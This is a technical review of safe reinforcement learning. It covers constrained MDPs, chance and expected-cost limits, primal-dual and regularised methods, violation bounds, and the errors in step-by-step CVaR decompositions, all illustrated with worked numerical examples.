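Suppose the current budget is 0.3 and the action has zero immediate cost and leads to one of two states with equal probability. With ℓ = 0.1, the raised threshold is 0.3 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.6.

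| Budgets for the two next states | True average | Partial sums after rounding | Within 0.3? | Within 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2, then 0.4 | No | Yes |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3, then 0.6 | No | Yes |

The first choice is feasible, but the algorithm would reject it without the raised threshold. The raised threshold also allows the second choice, whose expected cost is twice the budget. With ℓ = 0.01 the threshold would be 0.33. These errors add up over an episode, so ℓ has to shrink as the number of steps and states grows.

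The final policy earns at least the best feasible reward and exceeds each limit by at most ε. For a chance constraint, the error can loosen both the cost limit and the permitted failure rate, so the probability of a cost above d + ε is at most δ + ε. If δ and ε are both 0.01, the permitted failure rate doubles. McMahan also gives matching lower bounds, so no polynomial-time algorithm can offer a better guarantee for this whole class of problems unless P = NP.

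| Limit | Exact solution | Guarantee in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, randomised policy | Polynomial (linear program) | Exact |
| One expected-cost limit, deterministic policy | NP-hard | Keeps the limit, loses a little reward |
| One almost-sure or anytime limit | NP-hard | Keeps the limit, loses a little reward |
| One chance constraint on total cost | NP-hard even to find a feasible policy | Keeps the reward, exceeds the limit slightly |
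| Two or more almost-sure or anytime limits | NP-hard even to find a feasible policy | Keeps the reward, exceeds the limits slightly |

### Limiting the chance of ever being unsafe

Some chance constraints are much easier to solve. If the limit is on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, the agent only has to remember whether it has already done so. This yes-or-no flag doubles the number of states, whereas a running total can multiply it by thousands. For a fixed number of steps and a modest number of states, a linear program can find the best randomised policy.

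*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) extends this idea to problems with no fixed end. It adds one flag that stays at 1 until the first violation and another that equals 1 only when that violation occurs. The second flag adds up to 1 over an episode with a violation and to 0 otherwise, so its expected total is exactly the probability of ever being unsafe. The chance constraint thus becomes a limit on an expected total. A third added quantity tracks the discount, which applies to the objective but not to the risk.

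Strong duality then follows if some policy has a risk strictly below the limit. The proof uses the same averaging idea as for limits on expected cost, but it averages two policies by drawing one at random at the start of each episode and following it throughout.

Cordiano and colleagues go further and claim that their dual method converges to a single deterministic policy that is both optimal and feasible. Their proof assumes that the risk of successive policies converges, which need not happen. Suppose the risky action in the running example always leads to an unsafe state, and the permitted risk is 0.3. As in ordinary dual descent, the method keeps switching between always taking the risky action, which has a risk of 1, and never taking it, which has a risk of 0. The claim fails here because no deterministic policy earns the optimal reward of 0.3 without exceeding the permitted risk. It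 may still hold in problems where continuous noise makes the risk vary smoothly with the multiplier.

A more basic problem with chance constraints of this kind is that they count only the first violation. Cordiano and colleagues note that the optimal policy ignores safety altogether after that. For example, a robot that has hit one obstacle has no reason to avoid the next.

The optimal policy may even make the agent fail on purpose. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the agent must succeed in at least 25% of episodes at the lowest cost. The agent can do nothing, which costs 0 and always fails, or try, which costs 1 and succeeds half the time. The optimal policy is to do nothing in half of all episodes, chosen at random.

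Schmid and colleagues propose counting only the cost of safe episodes, since the battery power a crashed drone saved is of no use. Always trying is then as good as tossing the coin, and it succeeds twice as often. They tested this on a simulated delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with probability 0.6. The average cost of a successful trip fell from 21.8 to 19.7, because the robot no longer saved energy by abandoning some deliveries. However, failed trips can end up with a high cost, because the planner no longer counts it.

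### The case for limits on averages

Defenders of expected cost can reply that many budgets are averages. In McMahan's own example, a self-driving car has an anytime limit on fuel but an expected limit on carbon dioxide emissions, because the climate responds to total emissions, not those of a single trip. Some violations are also easy to reverse. Schmid and colleagues mention an office that reaches 26 °C in summer instead of 23 °C, which is unpleasant but does no lasting harm.

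A hard limit can also leave no useful policy. In the running example it reduces the reward from 0.3 to 0, and in other problems no policy meets it at all. If gusts of wind follow a normal distribution, a gust of any strength is possible, so no controller can keep a drone within fixed bounds with probability 1. A chance constraint can still be feasible in such cases, and Cordiano and colleagues show that it can be feasible even over unlimited time if the disturbances die away fast enough. Sootla and colleagues accept that almost-sure limits are too restrictive for some applications.

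Almost-sure guarantees also depend on knowing which outcomes are impossible. A costly outcome that never occurs in 1,000 trials could still have a probability of around 0.3%, but a planner that relies only on those trials will treat it as impossible. McMahan and Zhu leave open how an agent could learn a feasible policy without breaking an anytime limit during training.

Limiting the expected cost can also enforce a chance constraint, much as limiting expected visits to unsafe states bounds the chance of entering one. By Markov's inequality, an expected cost of at most 0.015 ensures at most a 5% chance that the cost exceeds 0.3. The problem stays easy to solve, but in the running example the limit allows the risky action only 1.5% of the time, while the chance constraint itself would allow 5%.

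These arguments are convincing for emissions and office temperatures, but not for a car that could run out of fuel. McMahan's 2025 algorithm can handle both kinds of limit in one problem, along with a chance constraint on wear to the vehicle. Its solution may exceed each limit by ε, so the car should carry ε more fuel than the planner assumes.

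## Does the guarantee cover the policy that is deployed?

A limit on expected cost is weaker than a limit on the cost of every episode, and it is useful only if it applies to the deployed policy. Many theorems about Lagrangian methods bound an average over all the policies from training. Whether that bound applies to the deployed policy depends on how people choose that policy when training ends.

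### A ten-round cycle

In the running example, dual descent can produce policies whose average is exactly optimal, even though none of them is optimal on its own. Suppose the multiplier λ starts at 0.985, the step size is 0.1, and the agent finds an exact best response to λ in every round. As in the earlier run of dual descent, the agent takes the risky action whenever λ is below 1, which raises λ by 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.07. It takes the safe action whenever λ is above 1, which lowers λ by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03.

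| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.985 | 1.055 | 1.025 | 0.995 | 1.065 | 1.035 | 1.005 | 0.975 | 1.045 | 1.015 |
| Policy | risky | safe | safe | risky | safe | safe | safe | risky | safe | safe |

After round 10, λ is back at 0.985 and the cycle repeats forever. The average cost and average reward are both exactly 0.3, and that reward is the best possible. But no single round produces the best policy. Stopping training at any round gives either a policy whose cost is more than three times the limit or one that has zero reward.

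A smaller step size does not help. With a step size of 0.01 and λ starting at 0.9985, λ stays ten times closer to 1, but the sequence of policies is the same. An engineer who monitors only λ would conclude that training had converged.

Gradual policy updates don't necessarily remove the problem either. Lu and colleagues ran the primal-dual method NPG-PD for 1,000 rounds on a version of this example with the constraint's sign reversed, and the policy kept oscillating around the optimum.

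### Drawing a policy at random

The standard theorems cover the mixture policy, which here draws "always risky" with probability 0.3 and "always safe" with probability 0.7. If the agent draws again before every episode, it behaves exactly like the best policy. But the guarantee holds on average over the draw, and doesn't cover the particular policy drawn. If a company draws once for each robot in a fleet and installs that policy permanently, about 30% of its robots will take the risky action every time.

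Even an agent that draws a new policy for each episode can have much more variable costs than one that randomises at each step. Suppose an episode consists of ten choices between a safe action and a risky one, each risky action has a cost of 1, and the limit on expected total cost is 3. An agent that takes the risky action with probability 0.3 at each step, independently, incurs a cost of 7 or more in about 1% of episodes. An agent that draws the always-risky policy with probability 0.3 at the start of each episode, and the always-safe policy otherwise, incurs a cost of 10 in 30% of episodes. Both have an expected cost of 3, so they are equally safe by the CMDP's constraint.

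The other common complaint about mixture policies is that the agent needs memory to store every policy from training. A policy table for ten states and four actions takes only 320 bytes, but storing one for each of the 49 million rounds that NPG-PD's theorem can require would take 16 gigabytes. Neural networks are far larger than such a table.

Having a guarantee only for the mixture is a smaller problem than it may seem. In a tabular problem with known transition probabilities, one can average the occupancy measures and extract a single policy with the same expected reward and cost. With one cost limit, two saved policies are always enough to match or beat the full mixture, because choosing the weights is a linear program with two constraints and so has an optimal solution with at most two non-zero weights. In the example, these are 0.3 for one risky policy and 0.7 for one safe policy. Choosing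 the weights this way requires accurate measurements of each saved policy's cost.

Averaging the parameters of neural networks is not a substitute for mixing the policies. Suppose a single parameter θ gives the risky action a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), with θ = 10 for the risky policy and θ = −10 for the safe one. With weights of 0.3 on the risky policy and 0.7 on the safe one, the average parameter is −4, which gives the risky action a probability of 0.018 instead of 0.3. The resulting policy is safe but nearly useless, and in other networks the error could make the risky action too likely.

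### Updating the multiplier after training

In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) propose instead to keep adjusting the multipliers while the deployed agent runs. Their motivating example is a robot with a base and two regions to monitor. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base.

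The best policy tosses a fair coin between the two available moves at every step, which divides the robot's time equally among the three places. Now suppose an engineer tries to produce this behaviour with fixed rewards of 1 per step at the base, λ₁ in region 1 and λ₂ in region 2. No choice of weights singles out the right policy:

- If the weights differ, the robot ignores the region with the lower weight.
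- If they are equal and below 1, it returns to the base at every second step. That leaves half its time for the two regions, which together need two thirds.
- If they are equal and above 1, it stays forever in whichever region it enters first.
- If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same.

The last pair of weights solves the dual problem but, as in the running example, does not help find the policy because it does not rule any out.

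Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore use a form of state augmentation. During training, they sample many values of the multipliers, let the policy observe them along with the state, and train it on the corresponding weighted rewards. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do this. The deployed agent then repeats two steps for as long as it runs:

1. Follow the policy for a block of T₀ steps with the current multipliers.
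2. Raise each multiplier by η times the average shortfall in its requirement during the block, or lower it by η times the surplus, but never below zero.

Each multiplier records how far the robot is behind on one region. When the multiplier for region 1 gets high enough, the policy sends the robot there until it catches up. In a simulation with blocks of ten steps and η = 0.5, the probability of staying in region 1 kept jumping between 0 and 1, yet the robot spent a third of its time there overall.

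Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average meets every requirement with probability 1, and that the expected reward is close to the best possible if η is small. The first result applies to a single endless run, so it is in one respect stronger than a limit on an expectation, which allows some runs to be bad if others are good. The proof assumes that some policy exceeds every requirement and that each block gives an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run performance. In a harder test with four regions, all 100 runs met the requirements over 200,000 steps.

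The guarantee puts no limit on how long the agent takes to catch up. From the update rule, the total shortfall in a region is at most λ/η blocks. With λ near 1 and the settings above, the robot may be about 20 steps behind, which is negligible over a year of patrolling but serious if the whole mission lasts 20 steps.

In the running example, continuing the updates gives exactly three risky episodes in every ten, and never two in a row. The best stationary policy exceeds three risky episodes in about 35% of ten-episode runs. The oscillating agent may therefore be the better choice when someone checks the budget regularly, even though none of the policies it switches between is optimal.

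This advantage disappears if an engineer exports the trained network and leaves the multipliers fixed at their last values. The network's weights are the same and the agent still runs normally, but the monitoring robot may now stay in one region forever.

Continuing to train an ordinary primal-dual agent after deployment is a poor alternative, because the agent has to relearn its policy each time a change in the multipliers requires a switch. In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' simulation of this approach, the multiplier for region 1 crossed 1 at about the 382,000th block, but the policy didn't switch until around the 390,000th, and the shortfall kept growing in the meantime.

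### Violations that cancel out

An agent that learns on real equipment in effect deploys every policy it tries. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) pointed out in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that the usual way of adding up the agent's constraint violations allows error cancellation, in which unused allowance in one episode offsets a violation in another.

There are two ways to measure violations over K episodes, where πₖ is the policy in episode k:

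- soft violation = max(0, Σₖ (C(πₖ) − d))
- hard violation = Σₖ max(0, C(πₖ) − d)

In the ten-round cycle, the three risky rounds exceed the limit by 0.7 each and the seven safe rounds fall below it by 0.3 each, so the excess and the slack both total 2.1. The soft violation is therefore zero after every full cycle, while the hard violation grows by 2.1 per cycle and reaches 210 after 1,000 rounds. A bound on hard violation implies the same bound on soft violation, but not vice versa. Hard violation is still computed from expected costs, so bounding it does not limit the cost of individual episodes.

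Efroni and colleagues analysed two algorithms that solve a linear program in each episode and two that use multipliers. All four have bounds that grow as √K. The bounds for the linear-programming algorithms cover hard violation, but those for the multiplier algorithms cover only soft violation.

The difference comes from how each method chooses its next policy. The linear program includes the cost limit, so its solution can break the true limit only because of errors in the estimated model, and these errors shrink as data accumulate. A multiplier method solves a penalised problem without a limit, so its solution can break the limit even when the model is exactly right, as the ten-round cycle shows. Efroni and colleagues left open whether a multiplier method could ever match the stronger guarantee.

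Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave the first positive answer. They use an augmented Lagrangian, which replaces the linear penalty on cost with a quadratic one. In the running example, each round chooses the p that maximises

p − max(0, λ + η(p − 0.3))² / (2η),

and then sets λ to max(0, λ + η(p − 0.3)). With λ = 0.985 and η = 0.1, as in the ten-round cycle, the first round gives p = 0.45 and λ = 1. The second round gives p = 0.3, and neither number changes again. A linear penalty makes the objective a straight line in p, so the maximum is at one end unless the line is flat. The quadratic penalty bends the line and puts the maximum in between.

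With this change, the hard violation grows only as √K even when the agent has to learn the model. But the algorithm needs a known policy with some slack, and it must run that policy before trying any other. For ten states, four actions, ten steps per episode and a slack of 1, the formula gives an initial phase of around 16 million episodes, up to constants and logarithms. Because the quadratic penalty depends on the policy's total expected cost, each round's problem is also harder than an ordinary MDP, and the algorithm has to solve a series of MDPs to find each policy.

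Sometimes the theorem is about a policy that never ran at all. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, study agents that must learn a compact description of a continuous environment. To collect varied data, their algorithms mix random actions into the policy that they execute. The policies they return do not contain these actions, so there are two sets of bounds:

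| Violation after K episodes | Returned policies | Executed policies | Ratio for K = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | √K | K^(3/4) | 32 |
| Hard | √K | K^(7/8) | 178 |

The ratios ignore constants, but they show how much exploration can matter. A robot may hit a wall while exploring even if the returned policy would have avoided it. Zhou and colleagues explicitly distinguish bounds that cover exploration from bounds that cover only the returned policy, which is good practice. They add that neither kind implies safety in each episode of learning.

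### Making the last policy converge

Since 2023, researchers have mostly tried to make the last iterate converge. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Wei and colleagues add two regularisation terms to the Lagrangian, both with weight τ. One rewards the policy for entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, and the other keeps the multiplier from growing too large.

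Entropy removes the ties that cause the trouble. In the running example, the best response to λ becomes

p = 1 / (1 + e^((λ − 1)/τ)),

which falls smoothly from near 1 to near 0 as λ rises. With τ = 0.1, for instance, λ = 1.085 gives p = 0.3. So the right multiplier now singles out the right policy, which no multiplier could do before.

However, the second term shifts the answer. The multiplier stops changing when p = 0.3 + τλ, which is slightly above the limit. With τ = 0.1, the two equations meet at p = 0.404, and with τ = 0.01 at p = 0.310. A method can therefore settle smoothly on a policy that breaks the limit, without anything looking wrong in the training curves. Ding and colleagues address this by aiming for a slightly lower cost limit, and they prove that the last policy can then meet the true limit.

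Reducing τ also reduces the error, but it makes the policy more sensitive to λ. At τ = 0.01, raising λ from 1.00 to 1.01 lowers p from 0.50 to 0.27, so the multiplier has to move in very small steps or the oscillation returns. This trade-off is much of the reason the guaranteed convergence is so slow. For a single limit, Ding and colleagues' bound is on the order of 1/ε⁶ updates to reach an accuracy of ε. A second algorithm in the paper converges exponentially, but its rate depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily slow.

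*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) extended regularisation to any number of limits and to agents that learn the model as they go. Each episode requires only evaluating the current policy, which takes much less computation than the 2023 algorithm, and the agent does not need a known safe policy. The hard violation grows as K^0.93. Because this is slower than K, the share of episodes that exceed the limit by any fixed amount goes to zero, but slowly. After a million episodes, K^0.93 is about 380,000, compared with 1,000 for √K, the rate that linear programming achieves.

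Müller and colleagues' simulations are more encouraging than the bound. On a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps, the ordinary primal-dual method kept breaking the limit, and changing its learning rate made the oscillations faster or slower but not smaller. Regularisation damped the oscillations. They chose the settings for these runs by experiment, because with the theorem's settings the benefit takes many episodes to appear.

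No algorithm can guarantee safety in every episode without further assumptions, because an agent with no prior information about its environment cannot tell that an action is unsafe until it has tried it. Liu and colleagues' 2021 algorithm OptPess-LP avoids this problem only because it starts with a policy known to be safe.

### Speed and coverage

Two 2026 papers by Lu and colleagues address the speed of last-iterate methods and the assumptions behind them. The first, from May, again uses the augmented Lagrangian, and solves each round's problem with policy gradients so that the method also works with neural networks. The method takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds and a total of 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations.

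The second paper, from October, starts from dual descent with entropy. In its nested version, the algorithm trains the policy almost fully for each value of λ, and Lu and colleagues prove a rate of 1/ε². They then show that a single policy update per step of λ suffices if λ moves slowly enough, because the best response then also moves slowly. This simpler version has a rate of 1/ε⁵. Training the policy well for the first λ, before the alternation starts, improves the rate to 1/ε^3.5, because the policy then stays in a region where each update roughly squares the remaining error. With M policy updates per step of λ, the exponent is 2 + 3/2^M, so a second update lowers it from 3.5 to 2.75.

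| Method | Order of updates | At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants | Needs coverage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD, mixture policy only | ε⁻² | 10⁴ | No |
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | ε⁻⁶ | 10¹² | Disputed |
| Müller and colleagues, regularised | ε⁻¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | No |
| Lu and colleagues, augmented Lagrangian | ε⁻⁶ | 10¹² | Yes |
| Lu and colleagues, single updates | ε⁻⁵ | 10¹⁰ | No |
| The same with a trained starting policy | ε^−3.5 | 10⁷ | No |
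| The same with nested training | ε⁻² | 10⁴ | No |

At a million updates per second, 10²⁰ updates would take about three million years and 10⁷ would take ten seconds. The constants differ between methods and can be large, so the table is a better guide to theoretical progress than to actual running times. Still, the nested method now has the same exponent as the mixture policy, so a guarantee for a single policy no longer requires a larger exponent.

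In the October paper, the "last iterate" is a policy trained from the original starting point with the final λ, after the main loop has ended. The algorithm returns this policy. An engineer who skips this step and deploys the policy from the main loop would be using one that the theorem does not cover.

The guarantee in the May paper requires coverage, which means that an episode can start in any state. Policy gradients weight each state by how often the agent visits it, so without coverage the agent learns little about states it rarely reaches. If the least likely starting state has probability ρ, the bound on the training error in each round grows as 1/ρ². This factor is 100 million for 10,000 equally likely starting states, and the bound is infinite for a robot that always starts from the same place. Lu and colleagues name this dependence as a main limitation.

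In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer could satisfy the theorem's assumption by starting training episodes in random states. In a CMDP, random starts change the problem, because the best policy depends on where the agent starts. In the earlier example with a left and a right state, an agent trained with both starts equally likely learns to always move, which breaks the constraint if the deployed agent always starts on the left. The guarantee can therefore fail to cover the problem that the engineer wanted to solve, even though random starts satisfy the assumption.

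It is not always clear which results depend on coverage. Ding and colleagues write that their regularised method does not need an exploratory starting distribution, but the October paper lists the method among those that need coverage. The constants in Ding and colleagues' convergence theorem contain no starting probabilities, which supports their claim.

The October paper tests its method only with coverage, on two navigation problems with 21 and 25 states where every episode starts in a uniformly random state. The method converged faster than five earlier ones on these problems, without visible oscillation, but for a fixed starting state the paper has only a proof and no tests.

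### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about what the cost represents, which no theorem can resolve. Zhou and colleagues describe soft violation as the usual measure for budgets and long-run averages. It makes sense for a data centre's monthly energy use but not for collisions because, as Müller and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper, driving too cautiously tomorrow does not make up for hitting a wall today.

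The open theoretical question is whether a primal-dual method that takes little compute can learn an unknown model with hard violation of order √K, without a known safe policy. Until this is answered, the gap between K^0.93 and √K is a reason to prefer linear programming when the problem is small enough and violations during learning cause real harm.

A fairly simple experiment would give more useful evidence for large neural networks. It would save policies throughout the later part of training, measure each one's expected cost on fresh episodes from the intended starting state, and compare plain multiplier methods with regularised methods using the same amount of computation. The plain methods might do better than the ten-round cycle suggests, because their policies are already random and change gradually. If their late policies stay close to the limit, last-iterate guarantees matter less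 in practice than the theory implies. If those policies keep crossing the limit while the regularised ones settle, engineers should stop deploying the last policy by default.

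## Can tail risk be optimised one step at a time?

A chance constraint limits how often bad episodes happen, but not how bad they are. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) accounts for severity by averaging over a given fraction of cases, say, the worst 5%, but a policy with a good CVaR is harder to compute than one with a good average.

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on dynamic programming, which works out the best action in each state from the values of the states that may follow. This method is valid for expected reward because the best action in one state does not depend on what would have happened in another, but the best action for CVaR can depend on it.

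*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a single decision. The agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability. In A it can pass for a reward of 0, or gamble for a reward of 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. In B it always gets 10. Gambling has an expected reward of 40, so an agent that maximises expected reward gambles in A regardless of the reward in B.

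Now suppose the agent maximises the average reward over the worst half of episodes. If it passes, the worst half is the episodes that start in A, and the average is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the episodes that lose 50, which are 20% of all episodes, and some of the episodes in B. Their average is −14, so the agent should pass. But if the reward in B were 1,000 instead of 10, the worst half under gambling would be all the episodes that start in A. Their average would be 40, so the agent should gamble. The best action in A therefore depends on the reward in B, even though the agent is not in B.

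### Value-at-risk, CVaR and entropic risk

Value-at-risk (VaR) is a quantile. For a reward X and a risk level α between 0 and 1, it is the largest z for which P(X < z) ≤ α. At α = 0.3, gambling has a VaR of 10 and passing has a VaR of 0. Gambling therefore ranks higher, because VaR at this level does not depend on the size of the loss in the worst fifth of episodes.

CVaR has two equivalent definitions. The first is a maximum over a threshold z:

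CVaR(X) = max over z of { z − E[max(z − X, 0)] / α }.

The expectation is the average shortfall below the threshold z, and the VaR is always one of the best thresholds. For the gamble at α = 0.5, the best threshold is z = 10. The average shortfall is 0.2 × 60 = 12, so the CVaR is 10 − 12/0.5 = −14.

The second is a minimum over reweighted outcomes. If outcome xᵢ has probability pᵢ, then

CVaR(X) = min over w of Σ wᵢxᵢ, where the weights wᵢ add up to 1 and 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ pᵢ/α.

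A hypothetical adversary can make any outcome up to 1/α times as likely. At α = 0.5, the adversary doubles the probability of the loss from 0.2 to 0.4, leaving 0.6 for the reward of 10. The expected value is then −20 + 6 = −14, as before.

Entropic risk is −(1/β) log E[e^(−βX)], where a larger β means more aversion to risk. Unlike CVaR, it suits dynamic programming, because the exponential of a sum is a product, with one factor per step. The gamble is worth 12.8 with β = 0.01 and −7.8 with β = 0.02, whatever B pays. However, β is hard to interpret. An engineer can decide to care about the worst 5% of episodes, but it is much less clear what β = 0.02 means, and its effect changes with the units of reward.

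### Risk of the whole return and risk at each step

Static risk applies the risk measure once, to the total reward of an episode, while nested risk applies it at every step. Under nested risk, the value of a state is the CVaR of the immediate reward plus the next state's value, taken over the possible next states. Nested risk is easy to compute with dynamic programming, but it is a different quantity from static risk.

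Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of losing 1 at each of ten steps, independently. In the worst 10% of episodes, it loses about 2.8 on average. The nested version at the same level gives a total of 10, because it includes a loss of 1 at every step. A loss that large occurs in one episode out of ten billion.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proves that static CVaR equals the worst expected cost when an adversary can multiply the transition probabilities, provided the product of the multipliers along any episode is at most 1/α. At α = 0.1, the adversary can make one event in an episode ten times as likely, or two events about three times as likely each. Nested risk applies this limit to each step separately instead of to the whole episode. According to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and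 colleagues, 2026), nested risk tends to produce policies that are hard to interpret and often too conservative.

Nested risk is a reasonable choice for a user who wants caution applied again at each step, but it does not measure the average over the worst 10% of episodes.

### Adding the accumulated reward to the state

Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 how to optimise static CVaR exactly, using the definition with a threshold. For a fixed z, the agent only has to minimise the expected shortfall below z, and an expectation is something dynamic programming can handle. The shortfall depends on the whole episode's reward, so the agent has to know how much it has earned so far. The method therefore has two levels:

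1. For each threshold z, add the accumulated reward to the state and find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall.
2. Pick the z that gives the highest CVaR.

In the example with z = 10, the expected shortfall in A is 24 for gambling and 10 for passing, so the agent passes. The CVaR is then 10 − 0.5 × 10/0.5 = 0. No other threshold gives more than 0, so the method finds the right action and value.

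The added quantity resembles the remaining allowance in Sauté RL and has a similar drawback. It is continuous, and in problems with no fixed end it is also unbounded, because the method must divide the distance to the threshold by the discount factor at every step. Many researchers considered the method impractical for this reason.

It also has a less obvious problem when the task never ends. In Bäuerle and Ott's version, the agent gets no signal until the end of the episode, when it is penalised for the shortfall. Muni and colleagues prove that for discounted problems with no end, the only bounded solution of the resulting equation is zero everywhere. A computation that starts from a table of zeros, as is usual, therefore converges at once and returns zeros, which would mean that no policy ever falls short.

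Muni and colleagues fix this by penalising the agent at every step for the change in its shortfall. The penalties add up to the same total, but the equation now has the correct bounded solution. They also show that the extra state can be clipped to a finite range without any loss. If the agent is sure to miss the threshold, it should maximise expected reward, and if it is sure to reach the threshold, any action will do.

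A grid over the clipped range then gives upper and lower bounds on the best CVaR. With rewards between −1 and 0, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, guaranteeing that each bound is within 0.1 of the best CVaR takes about 36,000 grid points per original state. That is a lot, but the bounds show how large the error can be. Muni and colleagues tested the method on a small grid world with craters, where a more risk-averse robot took a longer, safer route. They have not yet tried it with neural networks.

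Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, use the same step-by-step charges for problems of fixed length. They prove that an optimal policy needs no randomness and no history beyond the accumulated cost. Their general upper bound on the number of samples grows as 1/α² for CVaR, so at α = 0.05 it is 400 times as large as for expected cost. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same approach to learn from human preferences when some of the feedback is corrupted.

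### Adding the risk level to the state

Chow and colleagues started from the other definition, the minimum over reweighted outcomes. Pflug and Pichler had proved that for a fixed policy, this minimum splits into steps. If the adversary gives next state s a weight of wₛ instead of its probability pₛ, then

CVaR at level α = min over w of Σ wₛ × (CVaR in state s at level αwₛ/pₛ).

So the agent only has to track the current risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1. Chow and colleagues turned this formula into an algorithm that finds policies by choosing the best action for each combination of state and risk level. They proved error bounds for a grid of risk levels and used the algorithm to plan paths on maps with thousands of cells. A single run also seemed to give the best policy for every initial risk level. For eight years, researchers generally accepted that the method was exact if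 the grid was fine enough.

### The swapped maximum and minimum

The true problem is to choose the policy that does best when an adversary then chooses the worst weights for it, which is a maximum over policies of a minimum over weights. Chow and colleagues' algorithm chooses the best action for each risk level, and the risk level depends on the weights. It therefore computes a minimum over weights of a maximum over policies, which can exceed the true value.

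In the example at α = 0.5, a weight of w on state A also sets the risk level in A to w. The table gives the weighted value for three choices of w.

| Weight on state A | Gamble | Pass | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The agent has to choose one action, which means one column. The lowest value for gambling is −14 and the lowest for passing is 0, so the best possible CVaR is 0. The algorithm instead takes the higher value in each row and then the lowest of those, which is 4. No policy achieves a CVaR of 4, because the agent would have to see which weights the adversary had chosen and switch actions in response. The agent can't do this, since the weights are only a device for calculating an average.

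Hau and colleagues point out that a finer grid cannot help. Solving the equation exactly gives 4, so refining the grid only brings the computed answer closer to 4. The algorithm also gives no sign of the failure, since it converges to a unique solution as the theory predicts.

In this example the algorithm assigns the same value to both actions, so it might still pick the right one. Hau and colleagues therefore give a second example with three actions, again at α = 0.5. The algorithm computes a CVaR of 100 and picks an action whose true CVaR is 0, although another action has a CVaR of 50. They show that raising one reward can make the loss arbitrarily large, and that similar failures can occur at any risk level strictly between 0 and 1.

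Pflug and Pichler's formula still works for evaluating a fixed policy, because there is no maximum to swap with the minimum. Each column of the table has the correct minimum. Only the formula's extension to choosing policies is wrong.

VaR avoids this problem for a different reason. Its formula for splitting the risk level between states is a maximum, because the goal is to find the division of permitted failures that gives the highest quantile, and two maxima can be swapped. At α = 0.3 in the example, the calculation assigns 0.2 of the permitted failures to the lost gambles and correctly gives a VaR of 10. A user who can accept a measure that ignores the size of the worst losses can therefore optimise VaR exactly while tracking only the risk level.

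Step-by-step recursion works less well for entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) than for CVaR. EVaR is the highest value, over all β, of the entropic risk minus log(1/α)/β. Hau and colleagues show that a recursion published by Ni and Lai in 2022 computes EVaR incorrectly even for a fixed policy. For a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and α = 0.75, the recursion gives 0.33, while the true EVaR is about 0.14.

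### How far the error spread

Hau and colleagues find the faulty step in several later papers. Stanko and Macek used it in a faster version of the algorithm in 2019, and Rigter and colleagues extended it in 2021 to agents that are uncertain about their environment. Ding and Feinberg claimed optimality for a related method. Chapman and colleagues used the result for safety analysis in 2019, although their work also hinted at the problem. Jin and colleagues applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles, where an overestimated CVaR could make a dangerous manoeuvre look acceptable.

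This line of work continued after the counterexample. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ni and Lai, 2024) recommends Chow and colleagues' algorithm for one class of problems and builds a more general recursion for another. The paper's new risk measure has an uncertainty budget for every state and action. If all the budgets equal 1, which the paper's assumptions allow, the measure becomes ordinary CVaR and the recursion becomes Chow and colleagues'. The example with states A and B therefore contradicts the paper's optimality theorem too.

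### Why the computed value is too high

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) prove that the value the algorithm computes is never below the true CVaR of the policy it returns. Any error therefore makes the policy look safer than it is.

Their explanation is that the risk level both records how the adversary has reweighted the outcomes and determines the agent's action. In the example with three actions, the agent takes action 2 if the risk level is at most 0.5 and action 1 if it is higher. The computed worst case leaves the level at 0.5, so the agent takes action 2. But the true worst half of episodes under action 2 corresponds to a level of 1, where the policy selects action 1. The recursion therefore never evaluates action 2 under its true worst case.

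Godbout and Durand prove that the computed value is correct exactly when one can assign every history a risk level so that the levels match the true worst case, obey the step-by-step formula and lead to the actions the policy takes. A policy that ignores the risk level always meets this condition, because changing the level cannot change its actions.

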